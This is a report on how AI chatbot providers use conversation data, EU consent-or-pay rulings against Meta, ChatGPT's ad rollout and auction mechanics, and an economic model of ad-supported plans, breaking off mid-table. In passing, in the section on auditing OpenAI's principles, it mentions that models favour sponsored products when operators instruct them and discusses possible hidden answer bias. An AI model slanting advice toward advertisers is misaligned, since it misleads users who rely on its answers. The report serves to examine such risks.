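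Tran and colleagues then asked whether people would give a chatbot access to other data in return for more personalised answers, or for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The table shows average willingness on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

| Data | For more personalised answers | For a $200-a-month plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
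| Device data and apps | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

The paper's abstract emphasises that respondents refused to trade access to their email even for the $200 plan. But they accepted the trade for their chat history, which they considered more sensitive. Perhaps they reasoned that the chatbot already had their chats, so there was little left to protect. These results are averages, and respondents disagreed a lot. Some people would surely trade access to their email for a $200 plan.

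This matters more for agents than for assistants, because an agent often needs the kinds of data that Tran and colleagues' respondents wanted to keep. Google's notice for Gemini lists call and message logs, contacts, screen contents, and cookies containing login information from a remote browser. Tran and colleagues asked only about hypothetical trades, so people might still grant this access when an agent needs it to finish a task they care about.

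The same participants also read 9,000 short descriptions of companies, hospitals, governments and others receiving their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate each use was. Tran and colleagues varied who received the data, where and why, which conversations they received, and what safeguards applied. Ratings did not differ detectably between advertising and research, or between hospitals and technology companies. People rated the use about four points lower out of 100 when nobody had told them about the data collection than when somebody had asked for consent in advance, and telling them without asking had almost the same effect as asking.

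These differences are small compared with the overall average of 37.6, which means people disapproved of most of the uses regardless of the safeguards. Each person also judged 30 repetitive descriptions and may have stopped paying attention to the details.

### When the risk is vague

Erlei and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to share data when they know the exact risk. On a simulated shopping site, 610 people chose between two baskets of products. The standard basket earned 20 coins and a basket personalised by AI earned 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To get the personalised basket, people had to submit three pieces of personal information, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. For comparison, some people submitted the same kind of information but faced the risk of a 30-coin increase from a lottery instead of a leak.

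Half of the groups knew that the chance of the price increase was 30%. Personalising was then worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. About half of the people personalised, whether they faced a leak or a lottery.

The other groups knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Personalising was still worth at least 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins on average, no less than the standard basket. Of those who faced the lottery, 56% personalised. The share fell to 42% when a leak could expose people's attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing, and to 34% when it could expose their age, gender and income. Each group had only about 100 people, and the difference between 56% and 42% was barely statistically significant.

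People in this experiment became more careful when the privacy risk was vague, which doesn't fit the idea that users ignore what they can't measure. However, they had just read about the risk and had to show they understood it by answering questions correctly. People who sign up for a free assistant don't have to show that they understand its terms. The 60% of Zou's respondents who didn't know their assistant's training policy may never have thought about the risk.

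Participants could also bid for a label that guaranteed a safe AI system in a second round. The label could save them at most 15 coins, but those who had personalised their basket bid an average of 17.7. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for transparency. But people in the lottery groups bid similar amounts for a service without the lottery, even though no privacy was at stake. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so people who were unsure what to bid could also have picked a number near the middle.

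### Does paying buy privacy?

If free users give their data in exchange for the service, subscribers might expect to keep theirs. The table compares the rules on using people's conversations to train AI models.

| Company | Free plan | Paid consumer plans | Business plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | On unless the user opts out | Same for Plus and Pro | Off unless the organisation opts in |
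| Anthropic | User has to choose | Same for Pro and Max | Off unless the customer opts in |
| Google | On for adults unless they turn it off | Same | Off without the customer's permission |

OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. A subscriber who pays $200 a month has the same default as someone who pays nothing, and both can turn training off and keep their chat history. But if a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

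Anthropic told users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans that to keep using it they had to choose by October 8, 2025 whether to allow training on their data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set data retention at five years for people who allow training and 30 days for people who don't. The Verge reported that the training switch in the pop-up presenting this choice was already on, so anyone who clicked "accept" without changing it agreed to training. Even if users refuse, Anthropic may train models for its safety team on conversations that its safety systems flag, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Its commercial terms rule out training on business customers' chats unless those customers join a special programme, submit feedback or otherwise opt in.

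When Google's Keep Activity setting is on, Google can train on a user's chats and have people review some of them. An earlier version of the setting was on by default for adults, according to Google's March 2025 notice. The current notice covers both subscribers and free users and has no separate training rule for people who pay. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reports that a user with a paid Pro subscription still got a warning about human reviewers.

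Users who refuse also lose more at Google than at OpenAI. With Keep Activity off, new chats don't appear in the user's history and some connected apps stop working. Deleting old chats only partly helps, because Google stores chats seen by human reviewers separately from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years. Business, education and government customers get much stronger terms. Google promises not to train models on their content or have people review it without permission.

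At all three companies, then, the terms depend on the type of customer rather than the price of a consumer plan. A likely reason is that a business, unlike a person with a $20 subscription, has trade secrets to protect, lawyers who read the terms and a large contract to take elsewhere.

For developers who built apps with Google's models, payment affected how Google could use their prompts. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use prompts from the unpaid service to improve its products, and reviewers could read them. Google did not use paying developers' prompts to improve its products.

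Research on mobile apps found a similarly weak link between price and privacy. *The Price is (Not) Right* (Han et al., 2020) compared 5,877 free Android apps with their paid versions. Where the free version contained code from other companies, 45% of the paid versions contained all the same code. Where the free version had permissions that Android calls "dangerous", such as access to location or contacts, 74% of the paid versions kept them all. When the researchers ran the apps and recorded the data they sent, 32% of the paid versions sent all the same data as the free ones.

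Many paid apps were therefore better than their free versions in at least some respect, but *Can You Pay for Privacy?* (Bamberger et al., 2020), which was based on the same set of apps, reported that buyers had no obvious way to tell which ones. The roughly 1,000 Android users surveyed for the article were more likely to expect good privacy practices from the paid version. Some of the 18% of Zou's respondents who had paid for a more private AI plan may have made the same assumption.

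These findings complicate the claim that free users scrutinise less than paying users. A subscriber who believes the fee pays for privacy has less reason to check the settings than a free user who suspects a catch.

### Consent or pay

Meta's offers to European users of Facebook and Instagram have become the main legal test of whether people can consent freely when it costs money to refuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) also requires very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to get this kind of consent before combining personal data from different services for advertising, and to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse.

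The dispute began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority prohibited Meta from combining data from different sources without users' consent. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can give valid consent to a dominant company, but that its dominance is a reason to doubt whether they were free to refuse. It also said that people who refuse data uses the service doesn't need must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

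Meta based its next offer on those words. From November 2023, Europeans had to either consent to fully personalised advertising or pay for a version without ads, which cost €9.99 a month on the web. When the European Commission objected, Meta replied that its subscription followed "the direction of the highest court in Europe" (Fortune, 2024).

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a stricter view in April 2024. It concluded that, in most cases, large platforms would not get valid consent if people could only choose between agreeing and paying. According to the opinion as quoted by Nordot, platforms that charge a fee should seriously consider offering another free option without behavioural advertising. The board also warned against making people pay for data protection. It promised broader guidelines on such offers, but in June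 2026 its document list, *Consent*, still showed nothing newer on them than the 2024 opinion.

In April 2025 the Commission decided that Meta had broken the DMA and fined it €200 million, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The decision covers only March to November 2024, the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes, because Meta added a free option with less personalised ads that November. The Commission objected mainly that the original offer had no such option, and it did not decide that a fee always makes consent invalid.

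The chocolate experiments suggest another reason to doubt what people's choices meant under the original offer. Accepting personalised ads was free, while refusing them cost €9.99. If being free adds to an option's appeal, some people who accepted the ads would have refused them had both options cost the same. Others will have accepted because they couldn't afford the fee. The number of people who clicked "accept" is therefore a poor measure of how many were happy to exchange their data for the service. A choice between two free versions, one with full personalisation and one with less, would be a much better measure, because being free would add equally to the appeal of both.

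Meta's newer offers come closer to this. The European Commission (2025) announced in December that from January 2026 Meta would give users an effective choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission planned to gather evidence on how the choice worked in practice.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), a federation of consumer groups, tested the January screens and was not satisfied. BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) describes two steps. Users first choose between paying for no ads and using the service with ads, and only those who pick ads then choose how personalised the ads should be. BEUC believes that full personalisation is probably preselected for most people, because Meta carried over the setting from the previous version. Meta had earlier shown a screen telling people that they were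 "all set" before they reached the second choice. It has now removed the screen, but BEUC thinks most users had already stopped there.

Meta warns people who choose less personalised ads that ad breaks may interrupt their browsing. BEUC objects to this too, arguing that a lack of data is no reason to add interruptions. But if each of these ads earns less, Meta has an economic reason to show more of them or make them harder to skip, since that recovers some of the money. Meta would then be collecting less data from these users and taking more of their attention. Both versions would still be free, but it is harder to say whether they would be "equivalent", as the DMA requires.

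In March 2026 BEUC was still calling on the Commission to impose regular penalty payments on Meta. In June an EU court partly sided with Meta, but the ruling was about its status as a gatekeeper, not its consent screens (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026).

In another case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court in September 2025 whether a company misleads consumers when it advertises an online service as free while exploiting their data. In January 2026, Meta was still offering Europeans use "free of charge with ads", which BEUC considers misleading because the company earns its money from their data. A ruling that such advertising is misleading could also affect how companies advertise free AI assistants, since it would depend on what the user gives up rather than on the kind of service.

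### Would a ban end free access?

The main argument for letting companies trade access for data is that the data pays for services that many people can't or won't buy. If the law forbids the trade, providers have to find the money elsewhere. In the earlier pricing example, a provider with $22 a month of outside income per user charged nothing. If a privacy rule halved that income to $11, the most profitable price would rise to $5.50, and the 27.5% of potential users least willing or able to pay would not sign up.

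Privacy rules can reduce advertising income. Erlei and colleagues cite Goldfarb and Tucker's finding that stronger privacy protection made online ads less effective. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Commission's 2025 decision a multibillion-dollar tariff and said it forced the company to offer an inferior service. Barczentewicz's *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* criticises the Commission for saying it is willing to ignore the economic harm that enforcement causes gatekeepers.

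But the European rules don't ban advertising, or even personalised advertising for people who freely agree to it. A provider could lose only the extra income that fully personalised ads would have earned from people who refuse them. Meta kept Facebook and Instagram free in Europe after it added the less personalised option. Meta is very profitable, though, and a provider that already loses money on its free users might cut back their service or start charging them.

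Google's 2024 developer terms gave developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom the same data protection on the free service as on the paid one. They could experiment with Google's models for free without letting Google use their prompts to improve its products. But any developer who offered an app to users in those places had to use the paid service. The terms gave no reason for these rules, although European data law is an obvious candidate.

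### Using AI chats to choose ads

Meta has also begun to use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and ads they see on its other services. It announced the change in October 2025 and put it into effect on December 16. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, to target ads. People could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to keep their chats out of the system altogether was to stop using the assistant.

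This meant existing users had to give up more information to use Meta AI, which remained free. The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues were close to neutral about a company using their chat history to improve product recommendations, with an average rating of 46.9 out of 100. They clearly opposed its use on social media, with average ratings of 26.6 for making their posts more popular and 32.6 for moderating what they see.

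Other providers set different limits on using conversations for advertising. Google stated in its May 2026 notice that it did not use Gemini chats to show people ads and would tell them if this changed. OpenAI does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, but it can still use them itself to select ads.

Meta's change did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea when it took effect. People there could still use Meta AI for free, so Meta was willing to supply the assistant without using their chats this way. It may have covered the cost with advertising on Facebook and Instagram, or accepted the cost because it hoped to extend the change to those places later.

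## How ChatGPT's free service became an advertising business

OpenAI was reluctant to carry ads at first. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described advertising as a "last resort". On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) it explained that they would let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. It brought the $8 Go plan to the United States on the same day and set out five principles for its ads:

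- Mission alignment: advertising supports OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are separate and labelled.
- Conversation privacy: advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for ads and always find some way to avoid ads.
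- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

### From an American test to 89 countries

OpenAI began showing ads on February 9 to logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans, according to its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The first advertisers each committed at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

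In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, though it gave no figures. It then expanded ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May it let businesses buy ads through a self-service website and pay for clicks instead of views, according to *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By August 11 ads had reached five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. OpenAI extended them to 31 European countries and India later that month, and on August 31 it announced the $1 billion annual rate.

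In October OpenAI introduced a format that shows several pictures from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The ad disappears when the image is ready. The user gives up little attention because they were waiting anyway, but the format gives OpenAI slightly less reason to shorten the wait.

By October 21 OpenAI was offering ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. The October total includes businesses that tried one campaign and stopped.

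The rules changed as the business grew.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can see ads | Logged-in American adults on Free and Go | Free and Go users in 89 countries, and some people who are not logged in |
| How OpenAI chooses between advertisers | Relevance to the chat | Relevance and the advertisers' bids |
| What advertisers pay for | Views | Views or clicks, with the option of aiming for sales |
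| Topics that ads must stay away from | Sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health and politics | Sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics |
| Where ads appear | Below the answer | Below the answer and, in a test, while an image is loading |

OpenAI changed its rules on permitted ads four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). The August change admitted some health and financial companies. It also changed the wording from "health" to "personal health", which seems to leave room for ads beside general questions about health products. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, reports ads on 29% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with under 3% in Google's AI Mode. The prompts were commercial questions,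 so the ads did not necessarily break OpenAI's rule.

None of these changes clearly breaks the five principles, which barely cover who may advertise or how much advertising a user will see. Battelle (2026) noticed this gap in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, in the week of the launch. OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying ads, and Battelle expected the small box under the answer to become much more sophisticated, as Google's and Facebook's early ads did.

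### How ChatGPT picks an ad

OpenAI runs its ad system separately from the model that writes the answer, so users still get an answer if the ad system fails. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the main steps in finding ads. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model trained for the task also reads the chat and nominates ads.

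Advertisers write a "context hint" that describes the conversations where their product might be useful. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) gives the limit as 280 characters. Advertisers also set the most they will pay, and OpenAI's guide for them, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, suggests starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click.

A "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then picks the winner. OpenAI has not published its formula, but in the usual version of this auction each ad gets a score:

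score = bid per click × chance of a click

The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score:

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's chance of a click

Suppose someone asks about mattresses. Seller A bids $5 and has a 1% chance of a click, for a score of 5 cents. Seller B bids $3 and has a 2% chance, for a score of 6 cents. B wins despite the lower bid. If the user clicks, B pays A's score divided by B's chance of a click, or 5 cents / 2% = $2.50. On average, OpenAI earns 5 cents each time it shows the ad.

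Now suppose the user's past chats suggest they like the kind of mattress A sells, and A's chance of a click rises to 1.5%. A's score becomes 7.5 cents, so A wins and pays 6 cents / 1.5% = $4 per click. OpenAI's average income per view rises from 5 cents to 6, so past conversations are worth money to OpenAI even if no advertiser reads them.

### What advertisers learn, and who is left out

Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw an ad, clicked on it or bought something afterwards. They do not receive chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations, according to OpenAI's user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages.

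A click can still give an advertiser a clue about the user's conversation. Advertisers may add tracking codes to their links, so a shop can tell which ad a visitor clicked. If the hint for that ad described people who had just lost their job, the shop can guess that the visitor was discussing job loss. The guess will sometimes be wrong, because a hint does not restrict an ad to matching conversations. SE Ranking found that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the prompt.

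Advertisers can also send information to OpenAI by installing its "pixel", a piece of code that reports purchases and sign-ups on their websites. OpenAI can use these reports to judge which ads lead to sales, and it learns some of what people do after they leave ChatGPT.

OpenAI does not show ads on its Plus, Pro, business or education plans, in temporary chats, or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It estimates age partly from when people use ChatGPT and what they discuss. It also bans political advertising.

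In the United States, OpenAI can choose ads using past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads unless the user turns this off. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, it started without personalised ads. There, it chooses ads based on the current conversation, rough location and language, according to Notebookcheck. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI plans to ask Europeans later whether they want personalised ads, and that people who decline will keep getting ads based on the current topic.

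That is close to the free option without behavioural advertising that Europe's privacy regulators urged large platforms to consider. But OpenAI can learn much more about a user from a single conversation than an advertiser can learn about readers from a newspaper page. Someone planning a holiday may mention their budget, their children's ages and a fear of flying in one chat, and the European version can use that chat too.

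### Three ways to avoid the ads

A user who doesn't want ads can pay, leave or accept a more limited free service. The cheapest plan without ads is Plus, which costs $20 a month in the United States. A Go subscriber already pays $8 a month and would have to pay another $12 to get rid of the ads.

Switching to another assistant is easy for someone who asks occasional questions, but harder for someone with years of chats and saved memories in ChatGPT.

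Free users can remove ads by choosing the ad-free option in the ad settings and accepting lower message limits. They may also lose tools such as image generation and deep research. When they reach a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn the ads back on. Go subscribers must give up Go to use this option. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models how such a menu of plans affects what everyone pays.

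Since both versions are free, the share of users who choose the one without ads could show how much people dislike the ads. OpenAI has not published how many do. Even that number could understate the dislike, because many people have never opened the ad settings, and others may dislike the ads but need the image tools.

### Can outsiders check the five principles?

The principle about choice and control is the easiest to check, because anyone can open the settings and see whether the switches exist. Researchers could also test whether they work by giving many accounts a history of chats about hiking, turning off personalisation on a random half, and counting the ads for boots that each half receives. They could not confirm that OpenAI removes deleted ad data from its servers within 30 days, as it promises. OpenAI's promise of a way to avoid ads also doesn't cover the price of the paid plans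 or the limits on the free one.

Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's privacy promise. More than 100,000 businesses have used its advertising tools, and any of them could expose OpenAI if its reports to advertisers contained people's conversations. But outsiders can't see what OpenAI does with the conversations internally. Battelle complained that a company can keep its promise not to sell data while still using the data to target people for advertisers.

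The mission alignment principle is too vague to test. Outsiders can see whether free users get higher limits as advertising grows, but not whether the ads paid for them. The long-term value principle is more specific, since a company either uses time spent as a target or doesn't. But OpenAI's targets are internal, as are the trust measures it cites as evidence that the ads do no harm.

Answer independence matters most to someone who relies on ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems and that ChatGPT cannot see an ad unless the user shares it. SE Ranking found that in 96% of placements the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise but doesn't prove that OpenAI kept it, because nobody knows how often the answers would have cited those companies if they had not advertised. Citations in the other 4% would not prove bias either,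 since a company with a relevant ad may also have a relevant website.

A randomised test would be better. A group of advertisers could toss a coin each week to decide whether to run their campaigns, while researchers asked ChatGPT the same shopping questions and counted how often it recommended each company. If recommendations rose in the weeks with ads, the promise would be false.

Even this test would miss a more general bias. OpenAI could give advertisers no influence over the model and still train it in ways that suit advertising, for example by favouring versions that steer more conversations towards shopping. Recommendations would then look the same in weeks with and without a particular campaign. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check for subtle changes without access to the training data and methods. An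 outside auditor would need to see what OpenAI measures when choosing which version of a model to release. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has biased its answers, although experiments show that many models will favour sponsored products when their operator tells them to.

### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran the first large study of who sees ads on ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses the study for a general audience. The researchers used a "sock puppet audit", creating accounts that posed as different kinds of people and recording what each account saw. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts to represent users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics.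 The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so an extra $50,000 would multiply them by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If 4% of conversations on a poorer account carried an ad, about 1.5% would on an account with $50,000 more. These estimates are sensitive to the rounding of 0.98. A true value of 0.975 would give 0.28 instead of 0.36, and 0.985 would give 0.47.

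The study doesn't show what caused the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted particular places, the system may have assigned different values to the audiences, or the simulated people may have talked about different things. The evidence on income is also weaker than the total of 127,000 conversations suggests, because income varied only between the 91 accounts. The researchers found no significant link between race and ads, but they warned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

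The difference by income could be larger among real users, because those who can easily afford $20 a month can pay to stop seeing ads.

The audit found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, which supports one part of answer independence. The ads usually promoted a company rather than a particular product, and retailers and information companies accounted for about 57% of the ads. The researchers described this as a first phase and expected the ads to change.

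### Less than a dollar per user

Advertising brings in about eight cents per weekly user per month. That is less than $1 a year, or 83 cents if ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. People who see ads bring in more than that, because the average includes subscribers without ads and people in countries that ads had not reached. Still, one Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, as much as ads bring in from at least 240 average users.

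Advertising is also a small part of OpenAI's income. Its total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). That is about fifty times the August figure for ads. Advertising's share has probably grown since August, but if it is still near 2%, losing 2% of other revenue to distrust would cancel out everything OpenAI earns from ads. On present income alone, the risk of biasing answers to please advertisers would outweigh the gain.

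OpenAI's incentive comes more from the ad revenue it hopes to earn later. It projected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030, according to the software company cloro, which cites The Next Web. The 2026 figure looks very hard to reach. Ads had probably brought in less than $300 million by the end of August, so OpenAI would have to earn about $2.2 billion from them in the last four months, a rate of more than $6 billion a year.

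To meet the 2030 projection, ChatGPT would have to bring in about $42 a year per user, fifty times as much as in August, even if it doubled its audience to 2.4 billion. Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI forecast $25 billion for 2030, which would still be more than $10 per user for that audience. OpenAI could raise revenue per user by showing more ads, charging more for each one or making people more likely to buy. It has room to show more, since SE Ranking found only one ad slot per answer and ads on about 26% of commercial prompts.

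OpenAI may find it difficult to charge advertisers more. Shops earned $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads, compared with $2.45 per visit from Google search ads (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). To get the same return as on Google, an advertiser would have to pay about $0.26 per click, but one account paid $1.72. A single account is weak evidence about prices, and OpenAI cites an online shop whose sales were three times its ad spending. But if Rijo's figures are typical, many advertisers are paying to experiment, and they will eventually want lower prices or ads that sell more.

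OpenAI expanded advertising to India ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to Eastern Mirror. The value of its shares will depend partly on whether investors believe the forecasts, so the company has a reason to develop advertising quickly even while it brings in little money. In August it said it would look for "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. A "native" ad usually resembles the material around it, which would be hard to combine with a promise to keep ads clearly separate.

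### A free year in India

In India, companies gave away plans that they normally charge for.

| Plan | Who could get it | Offer began | Free for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity Pro | Customers of the phone company Airtel | July 2025 | 12 months |
| Google AI Pro | Customers of the phone company Jio on certain 5G plans, at first only those aged 18 to 25 | October 2025 | 18 months |
| ChatGPT Go | People in India who signed up during the promotion | November 2025 | 12 months |

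Go normally costs 399 rupees a month in India, or about $4.40 according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, so a free year was worth about $53. Serving the user presumably cost OpenAI less than that, but ads that bring in under a dollar per user a year could not cover much of that cost. OpenAI must have hoped that people would start paying later, or that a larger audience would be valuable in other ways. Competition lawyers might ask whether such offers amount to predatory pricing.

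OpenAI introduced ads in India in August 2026 for logged-in adults on both the Free and Go plans. Its rules contain no exception for people who got Go for free. Someone who claimed a free year of Go in November 2025 could therefore see ads during about the last two months of that year, although OpenAI has not published how many people did.

These users signed up before OpenAI announced any advertising, so they could not have taken it into account. Once the ads arrived, they could avoid them only by paying for a more expensive plan or by switching to the Free plan and accepting its reduced limits. The first free years ended in November 2026. The chocolate experiments suggest that many people who took Go for free would not have paid even a small amount for it, so OpenAI may now find it easier to show them ads than to charge them 399 rupees.

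### What rival companies chose

Google and Microsoft both sell ads beside AI answers. Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. It also sells ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, where SE Ranking found them on 29% of commercial prompts, slightly more than in ChatGPT. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that the ads in Google's AI answers were mostly for clothing and electronics in November 2026.

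Google, by contrast, said in January that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, two days before OpenAI announced its test (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Google can wait because its search ads already make money from many of the same people, though "no current plans" commits it to very little.

Microsoft put ads in Copilot, its assistant, before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT. Companies that already advertise through Microsoft can reach Copilot users with the same campaigns, so Microsoft did not have to build a new advertising business. Microsoft also earns money from employers who buy Copilot for their staff.

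By contrast, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, started selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but has since left advertising entirely, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. A smaller company gives up less revenue by leaving, because big advertisers want large audiences. Perplexity also had paying customers to keep, as Zou's survey showed.

Anthropic has made Claude's lack of ads a selling point. In February 2026 it launched a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," and gave the commercials titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception". In a statement published at the same time, it argued that people often discuss personal matters with Claude, and that advertising would give the company a reason to keep them talking and look for chances to sell them something.

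Anthropic could make this promise easily because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers and has far fewer free users than OpenAI. At ChatGPT's August rate, even 100 million free users would bring in less than $100 million a year from ads. The campaign also helped Anthropic win customers from a rival. But users can check Anthropic's promise more easily than OpenAI's, because they only have to look for ads, not work out whether hidden payments have changed an answer. Anthropic left itself room to reconsider and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

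## A pricing model of an assistant with ads and subscriptions

The ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans can also affect people who pay for Plus. If ad revenue makes the cheaper plans better, fewer people will want Plus. If the ads make those plans worse, OpenAI can charge more to people who want to avoid them. Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out how these effects combine and who ends up better off. In the model, a provider without rivals chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of all its plans at once.

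### Selling subscriptions without ads

Each user has a valuation θ, the most they would pay for one unit of quality, and valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Quality, q, stands for anything the provider can improve by spending more on computing, such as a more capable model, longer reasoning or higher usage limits. A user gains θq minus the price. Serving a user costs the provider q²/2, so each additional unit of quality costs more than the one before. Money and quality are in arbitrary units.

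The provider knows how valuations vary but can't tell how keen any particular user is, so it has to offer several plans and let people choose. A user at 0.9 would pay up to 0.72 for a quality of 0.8, but would gain nothing at that price and would do better on a cheaper plan. The plan for people at 0.7, for example, offers a quality of 0.4 for 0.24. The user at 0.9 values that quality at 0.36, so would gain 0.12 by switching. To keep keen users on expensive plans, the provider has to leave them some gain, which economists call an information rent.

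This means that improving a cheap plan has a hidden cost. If 100 users value a unit of quality at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and the provider adds one unit to the plan for the user at 0.40, that user will pay 0.40 more. But the user at 0.41 values the extra unit at 0.41, so the provider has to cut that user's price by 0.01 to stop them switching down. That cut makes their plan more attractive to the user at 0.42, who also needs a cut of 0.01, and so on up to the user at 1.00. The cuts for these 60 users cost 0.60 in total, so the provider loses 0.20 before it pays for any computing.

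A user's virtual value is this net return on one more unit of quality. For valuations that range evenly from 0 to 1, it is

virtual value = θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

The virtual value is negative when θ is below 0.5, so the provider supplies nothing to those users. Above 0.5, it adds quality until the next unit would cost more than its virtual value, which with this cost function gives q = 2θ − 1. A user with θ = 0.9 gets a quality of 0.8, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to them. Their information rent is (θ − 0.5)² = 0.16, so the price is 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56.

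Half of all users get no service, even though many would pay more than it costs to serve them. The user at 0.4 would value a quality of 0.4 at 0.16, and the provider could supply it for 0.08. The provider doesn't offer it because it would then have to charge keener users less. The welfare case for ads in this model is that they can make it profitable to serve some of these people.

### Who gains when ads arrive

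Ad intensity, α, runs from 0 for no ads to 1 for the maximum. Ads affect users and revenue as follows:

experienced quality = q(1 − δα)

ad revenue = λqα + r(α − α²/2)

Here δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys. Ads could reduce quality by steering the user to a less suitable product, or by raising privacy worries that lead people to withhold details the assistant needs. The λ term represents the assumption that better service makes ads more valuable, for example because a richer conversation reveals more about what someone wants to buy. The r term is the money that ads earn regardless of quality.

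In one illustration, Ji and colleagues set δ to 0.6, λ to 0.2 and r to 0.15. These are not estimates for any real service. The user at 0.4 still has a virtual value of −0.20, but ads spoil 60% of each unit of quality, which reduces the loss to 0.08. Advertisers pay 0.20 per unit, so the provider earns a net 0.12 on the first unit and supplies a quality of 0.12, of which the user experiences 0.048.

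The table applies the paper's formulas to five users. "Before" means subscriptions only, and "after" means the provider can also sell ads.

| Valuation | Ad intensity after | Experienced quality before | Experienced quality after | Price before | Price after | Change in user's gain |
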